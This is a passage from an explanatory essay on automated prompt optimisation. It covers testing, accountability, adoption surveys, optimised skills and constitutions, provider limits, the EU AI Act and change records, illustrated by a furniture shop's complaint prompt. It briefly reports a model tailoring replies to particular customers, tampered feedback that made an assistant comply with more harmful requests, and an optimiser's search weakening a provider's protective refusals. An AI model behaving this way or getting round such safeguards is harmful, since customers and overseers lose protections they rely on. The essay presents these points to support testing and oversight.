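The last step is to test behaviour that the metric ignores. The shop can write test complaints from customers who press hard for refunds. If none of 59 representative replies contains a promise of a refund, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate of such promises for these complaints is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 replies without a promise.

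The shop can catch behaviour aimed at particular customers by sending the same complaint twice, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter. One version of the cracked-cot complaint might come from somebody who says they always trust the shop's advice, and the other from somebody who plans to check it with a safety expert. Both should get the same urgency rating and warning not to use the cot. Pairs like these would expose the strategy in the delusion task even if nobody had noticed it in the prompt.

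The shop should run these tests with the seed prompt too. If both prompts fail, the fault probably comes from the model or from something the two prompts share, and undoing the optimiser's edits won't fix it.

Tests can still miss problems, as Anthropic's did for several weeks. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continues to measure what individual lines do. It also plans to release riskier changes gradually. The shop could release its new prompt gradually too, by using it for a tenth of complaints in the first week and having someone read those replies before they go out.

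## Who decides what, and who answers for the result

By the time the furniture shop releases its optimised prompt, staff have chosen the labels and the metric, a program has chosen most of the wording, and a reviewer has approved the text. If a customer later gets a promise the shop can't keep, the shop will want to know which of these decisions caused it and who made it. That depends on how the shop produces its prompts:

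| Decision | Writing by hand | One optimisation run | Continuous optimisation after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Owner | Owner | Owner, who must check now and then that it still applies |
| Metric | Often none; the writer judges the outputs | Owner and developer, before the run | Owner and developer, though customers' ratings may become part of it |
| Examples | A few cases the writer has in mind | Staff choose and label them | New requests keep arriving, and staff or a judge label them |
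| Hard constraints | Writer, in the prompt or in code | Owner, in code and tests the optimiser can't edit | Owner, in code and tests the optimiser can't edit |
| Wording | Writer, often with a model's help | Optimiser, then a reviewer | Optimiser |
| Acceptance | Writer | The score picks a candidate and a person approves it | A rule set in advance, unless a person checks each change |
| Release | Owner | Owner | Automatic, unless the owner requires a signature |
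| Later changes | Whoever notices a problem | Nobody, until someone starts another run | Optimiser, on a schedule people set |

In a single optimisation run, people hand over little more than the wording of the prompt to the optimiser. With continuous optimisation, they can also let it accept and release new prompts, and then the rule for accepting a prompt may be the last thing a person decides.

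Victor Dibia of Microsoft Research, who worked on an optimiser for Microsoft's agent service, argues for continuous optimisation in the abstract of his talk *Agents That Improve Over Time* (QCon AI, 2026), due in mid-December. He thinks editing prompts by hand works for one agent but not for many. He would still have people review the proposed changes and release the best ones in stages. He also recommends testing new prompts where they can't have real effects. At the shop, that would mean a prompt under test couldn't text the duty manager.

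### How many teams use an optimiser

Zhang and colleagues report that only 9% of surveyed agents use any automated optimisation, but the figure's meaning changed along the chain of citations. They cite *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026), which took the figure from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

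Pan and colleagues asked developers how they construct each agent's system prompt, and got answers for 53 systems in production or pilot use. People wrote the prompts by hand for 34% of the systems, wrote them with a model's help for 45%, and used a prompt optimiser such as DSPy for 9%. Nie and colleagues describe the 9% as covering all automated design, including simple tuning with a model's help, but Pan and colleagues count that help in the 45%. Models therefore helped write the prompts for more than half the systems, but an optimiser tested and selected the text in very few.

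The 9% represents five of 53 systems, and with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. The survey ran from July to October 2025, so the share may well be higher now. Pan and colleagues, who include GEPA's lead author, also found many respondents through Berkeley-linked events and their own professional networks, so their respondents may have been more likely than most developers to have heard of prompt optimisers. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, one had tried automated optimisation.

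The interviewed teams preferred methods they could control and understand. A more basic obstacle is that 15 of the 20 evaluated their systems without a benchmark, relying on user feedback and on comparing versions in live use. An optimiser cannot work without examples and a metric. Dibia similarly thinks that how easy it is to create tests and how long a run takes matter more for adoption than how sophisticated the algorithm is.

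Nie and colleagues blame choices that developers have to make before a run, often without noticing them, such as which parts of a system the optimiser may edit and how much evidence it sees at each step. In one experiment, an optimiser improved programs for two data-science competitions, starting from either one large function or several small ones, with equivalent descriptions. On one competition, the best program built from small functions beat 87% of the entries on the leaderboard, against 73% for the large function. On the other, the large function did better, by 76% to 55%. These are the best of five runs, and on the first competition the average accuracy was almost identical. Still, a developer who picks the starting structure influences the result, and few would think to record that choice.

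### Text that a model drafts and text that a score selects

Many teams have a model draft their prompts, but few test the drafts systematically, so it matters whether the drafts are any good without such testing. Most of the recent evidence concerns coding agents, which read standing instructions from files. A context file such as AGENTS.md describes a software project to any agent that works on it. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when it judges the skill relevant.

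*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written context files. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and files drafted by a model lowered it by about 2. Neither change was statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of file was significant (p = 0.038), but it was one of four comparisons and wouldn't remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The paper's introduction gives this difference as 7%, but its results imply a little over 4 points.

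The agents did follow the files. They used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which raised costs by around a fifth, but they didn't solve significantly more tasks. An instruction can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without improving the outcome. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out model-drafted files for now and write down only what an agent couldn't learn from the project itself.

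Skills written by people have done much better. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), expert-written skills raised the average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. When three of those combinations had to write their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, sometimes the writing took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skill was confidently worded but wrong. The measured benefit of the expert-written skills is probably somewhat inflated, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

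*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports no reliable gain from using one model-drafted skill for each stage of data science work. These skills performed about as well as irrelevant text of the same length formatted like a skill.

Testing and selecting the text changes the picture. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had an agent study records of failed attempts, write up to four candidate skills for a task, and test each one. A separate reviewing agent could reject a candidate. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the pass rates on 83 SkillsBench tasks were:

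| Skill | All tasks (83) | Cybersecurity (7) | Science (14) | Finance (9) | Media (9) | Mathematics (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Drafted by the agent | 42.9 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 17.8 | 51.1 | 36.0 |
| Written by people | 56.4 | 68.6 | 67.1 | 37.8 | 68.9 | 40.0 |
| Optimised | 60.7 | 51.4 | 57.1 | 26.7 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

The optimised skills also beat the experts' skills by 4 to 5 points with a second model and with different agent software. But the comparison favoured the optimiser, which tuned a separate skill for each task, while the experts had written theirs for a whole class of problems without seeing the benchmark. The experts' skills still did clearly better in cybersecurity, science and finance, where an agent may struggle to work out from its own failures what a specialist knows.

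The optimised skills had two advantages over the drafts, because the optimiser read failures and tested its candidates. A pilot experiment in *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) partly separates the two. A coding assistant read one batch of failure records and edited the skills, without testing the edits before they took effect. Results improved substantially overall, but on a spreadsheet benchmark the edited skill did worse than the original. Reading failures may therefore produce much of the improvement, while testing catches edits that make a skill worse.

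Selection also needs enough tests to tell candidates apart. In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) optimised skills for three software projects, using tasks made from real past changes. They scored each skill by comparing the agent's work with and without it, where 0.5 meant no difference. GEPA's skills averaged 0.549 and SkillOpt's 0.501. With only 20 to 26 held-out tasks per project, neither gain could be distinguished from the agent's ordinary variation. The six runs cost about $2,000.

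They then asked a maintainer of one project to read the two skills written for it. The maintainer could judge the texts in a way that wasn't possible from the score, and found that both contained knowledge people normally get only by working on the project, padded with general advice the agent didn't need. On two open issues, the agent finished in less than half the time with either skill.

In an older comparison, *The Prompt Report* (2024) tested an experienced prompt engineer directly against an optimiser, DSPy. The task was to find posts expressing entrapment, a feeling of having no way out that is linked to suicide risk. The engineer tried dozens of variations, the best of which scored 0.53 on the development examples, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the right posts the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. After 16 iterations, DSPy produced a prompt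 that scored 0.548 on the test set, well ahead of the engineer's prompts.

The engineer's prompt contained a colleague's email about the project, pasted in twice by accident. Removing the second copy lowered the score by 0.07. The prompt also told the model to count only explicit statements of being trapped. This was a mistake because clinical experts had found that people often express the feeling indirectly. DSPy's prompt contained neither the email nor that instruction. The two prompts ran on different versions of GPT-4, so part of the difference may come from the model, and the comparison covers only one engineer and one task. Still, it shows that not every line in a handwritten prompt is there for a good reason. *The Prompt Report* concludes that combining automation with human revision worked best.

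### Whose rules are they?

DSPy is built on the view that people should specify the task and let a program choose the wording. If that is right, little of value is lost when people stop writing prompts, because the important part is specifying the task, which people still do.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, go further and argue that norms of cooperation can be "discovered rather than prescribed". A constitution, in this sense, is a written list of rules for a model's behaviour. They placed six agents in a simulated world where two teams gather materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least. An optimiser evolved the constitution over 30 rounds to maximise

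$$S=\max(0,\;0.5\,P+0.3\,V-0.2\,C),$$

where $P$ is the share of the projects completed, $V$ the share of agents still alive at the end, and $C$ the frequency of attacks and thefts.

Three general rules, that agents be helpful, harmless and honest, scored 0.249. A constitution that Claude Opus 4.5 drafted in one attempt, knowing the objective, scored 0.332, and the evolved one scored 0.556. The evolved constitution ranks its rules by priority, and the first is that agents must deposit any materials they are carrying before they move on or talk. The human-written rules also mentioned gathering, depositing and sharing, but didn't rank them.

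The optimiser found the rules by maximising a score whose weights people had chosen. Under these weights, a society that finishes every project amid constant attacks, with a third of its agents surviving, scores $0.5+0.1-0.2=0.4$, which is more than the peaceful society with the three general rules scores. Doubling the penalty for conflict would reverse the order. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, citing welfare economics, that any such formula rests on value judgements. Their experiment is therefore good support for a different position, that the metric is the real instruction and authorship has moved to the metric. The furniture shop's decision to base 60% of the score on urgency and 40% on helpfulness is likewise policy, though it looks like a technical setting.

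This position explains only the rules that affect the score. An optimised prompt can also contain many that don't, because an optimiser like GEPA accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole. Suppose a rewrite adds twelve rules, one of which corrects how polite complaints are rated. The score rises, so the optimiser accepts all twelve. If another of those rules tells customers to post broken parts back at their own expense, it may affect neither the match with the urgency labels nor the judge's score. The shop then has a returns policy that no one chose and no metric rewarded. If continuous optimisation adds one such rewrite a month, the prompt could contain over a hundred unreviewed rules by the end of the year.

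Even a rule that raises the score can be hard to defend. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns constitutions for marking private information in documents. One agent applies the current rules, another studies the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and two more write the new text. The system keeps a change if it raises the score on the same batch of documents. Under one rule it learned for medical records, the model marks a named subtype of heart failure in a patient's history as private, but not a general condition with no subtype. That may match the labels in the training data, but a hospital's privacy officer would probably not accept it, since "heart failure" also reveals a good deal about a patient.

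The format does make such a rule easy to find. Each rule stands alone, so a reviewer can question or delete one without rewriting the others. Some teams also set the list's length and structure in advance. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026), the optimiser must fill a fixed number of slots, divided into good and bad strategies. A cap like this keeps the list short enough for a person to read.

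Readable rules can still work poorly. The best scores in Thareja and colleagues' tests were 67.3 on legal documents and 26.7 on medical ones, on a 100-point scale like the one for entrapment. Each field had only 16 test documents. MAC beat GEPA and MIPRO in eight of nine comparisons, but a score of 26.7 means the system missed or wrongly marked most of what it should have found.

All three positions are partly right, because they fit different lines of the same prompt. "Go by danger and loss, not tone" came from the shop's own feedback. A line about checking the order date may be there because the score rewarded it, in which case its author is effectively whoever wrote the metric. The line about returns has no author until somebody at the shop approves the prompt and so becomes responsible for it, but that approval means very little if nobody has read the prompt.

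### Limits set by the model's provider

The shop's prompt ranks below the instructions of the company that made the model. Model makers train their models to behave in certain ways, and some publish their intentions. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026, and Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January. Both companies let businesses that build on their models shape much of the models' behaviour, within limits that a business's prompt isn't supposed to override. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, a business can restrict what Claude helps with but can't turn it against its users' interests.

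A deployer can run into this layer by accident. In the entrapment study, the first model often responded to a distressed post with mental health advice instead of a label. The provider presumably wanted the model to give such advice to someone in distress, but this made it useless for sorting posts, so the engineer changed models.

An optimiser would have scored the same advice as wrong answers and searched for wording that stopped it. In that study, this would have been harmless. In other cases, the behaviour that lowers the score may be a refusal the provider added to protect people. The tampered feedback made an assistant comply with more harmful requests, which shows that a search can weaken such refusals. A published specification describes what the provider intends, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every prompt an optimiser can find, so the shop needs to run its own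 tests of any protection it relies on.

### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the provider of a system, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Businesses that only use a system have fewer duties. The strictest rules cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit.

For these uses, the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. A business takes on the provider's duties if it makes such a change to somebody else's high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

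The definition doesn't mention prompts, so the Act doesn't directly settle whether changing one counts. But the test concerns the effect of a change, and it doesn't exempt changes made in words. On a plain reading, rephrasing an instruction without changing what the system does wouldn't qualify. A new prompt that made a recruitment system less accurate for some applicants might qualify, and one that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants would give it a high-risk purpose.

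If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider that optimises prompts continuously could try to use this rule by describing in advance what its optimiser may change and which tests every new prompt must pass. But the text leaves open whether a system with fixed weights and a changing prompt "continues to learn".

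American rules for medical devices use a similar idea. The Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes to an AI device, with the methods for testing them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Under both systems, a company benefits if it can specify in advance what its optimiser will be allowed to do.

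Sorting furniture complaints is unlikely to be high-risk, so the shop's main exposure is under ordinary consumer and contract law. In a similar case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to compensate him. The ruling concerned a small claim and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a shop whose program promises a refund probably wouldn't do better by arguing that an optimiser wrote the prompt.

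### A record of each change

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires technical documentation that includes the relevant changes over the system's life. A smaller business has its own reasons to keep such a record, because otherwise it can't tell whether a bad reply came from the prompt, the model or the metric. The shop's entry for one release might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
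|---|---|
| Change | Prompt 14 replaces prompt 13; full text of both attached |
| Reason | Polite complaints about dangerous goods rated too low |
| Models | Exact versions of the executor, the optimiser model and the judge |
| Search | GEPA, started from prompt 13; settings, meta-prompt and number of candidates tried |
| Metric | Version 6, with code, rubric and feedback text; last changed by the programmer, approved by the service manager |
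| Examples | Version 9, with the names of the staff who labelled them |
| Edits by hand | Reviewer deleted the rule about lamps and restored the refund rule |
| Result after those edits | 228 of 300 held-out complaints right, against 210 before; 36 ratings corrected, 18 spoiled |
| Fixed rules | No refund promised in 299 test replies |
| Approval | Reviewer read the whole prompt and the 18 spoiled cases; accounts team approved the wording on refunds; service manager approved release |
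| Release | A tenth of complaints for one week, then all; prompt 13 kept for a quick return |

The test results on record have to come from the edited prompt. If the reviewer changes the text after the last test and nobody tests it again, the record describes a version that was never used with customers.

Changes to the metric need their own record and the same kind of approval as changes to the prompt. If somebody raises the weight on helpfulness in March and the optimiser drops a caution from the prompt in April, a record of prompts alone will show the April edit but not the March change that led to it.

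Software teams already have most of the tools for this. Kozyrev and colleagues point out that skills are plain files, which a team can version and review like any other source file. But version control normally records whoever saved a line as its author. An engineer who saves a page of optimiser output will appear to have written every rule on it, so the entry should state that an optimiser produced the text and name the person who reviewed it.

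Under continuous optimisation, prompts may go into use without anyone approving them individually, so the record has to show who approved the arrangement. The arrangement includes the acceptance rule, the kinds of edit the optimiser may make on its own, the changes that must wait for a person, and an expiry date for the permission, so that somebody has to look at the accumulated text. Zhang and colleagues recommend budgeting for optimisation as a recurring cost, and that budget should include the reviewer's time.

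The shop should also store the prompt and model version with every reply it sends. To test these records, it can pick an old reply at random and give it to someone who had no part in the work. That person should be able to find the prompt that produced the reply, the evidence for using that prompt, and the name of whoever approved it.
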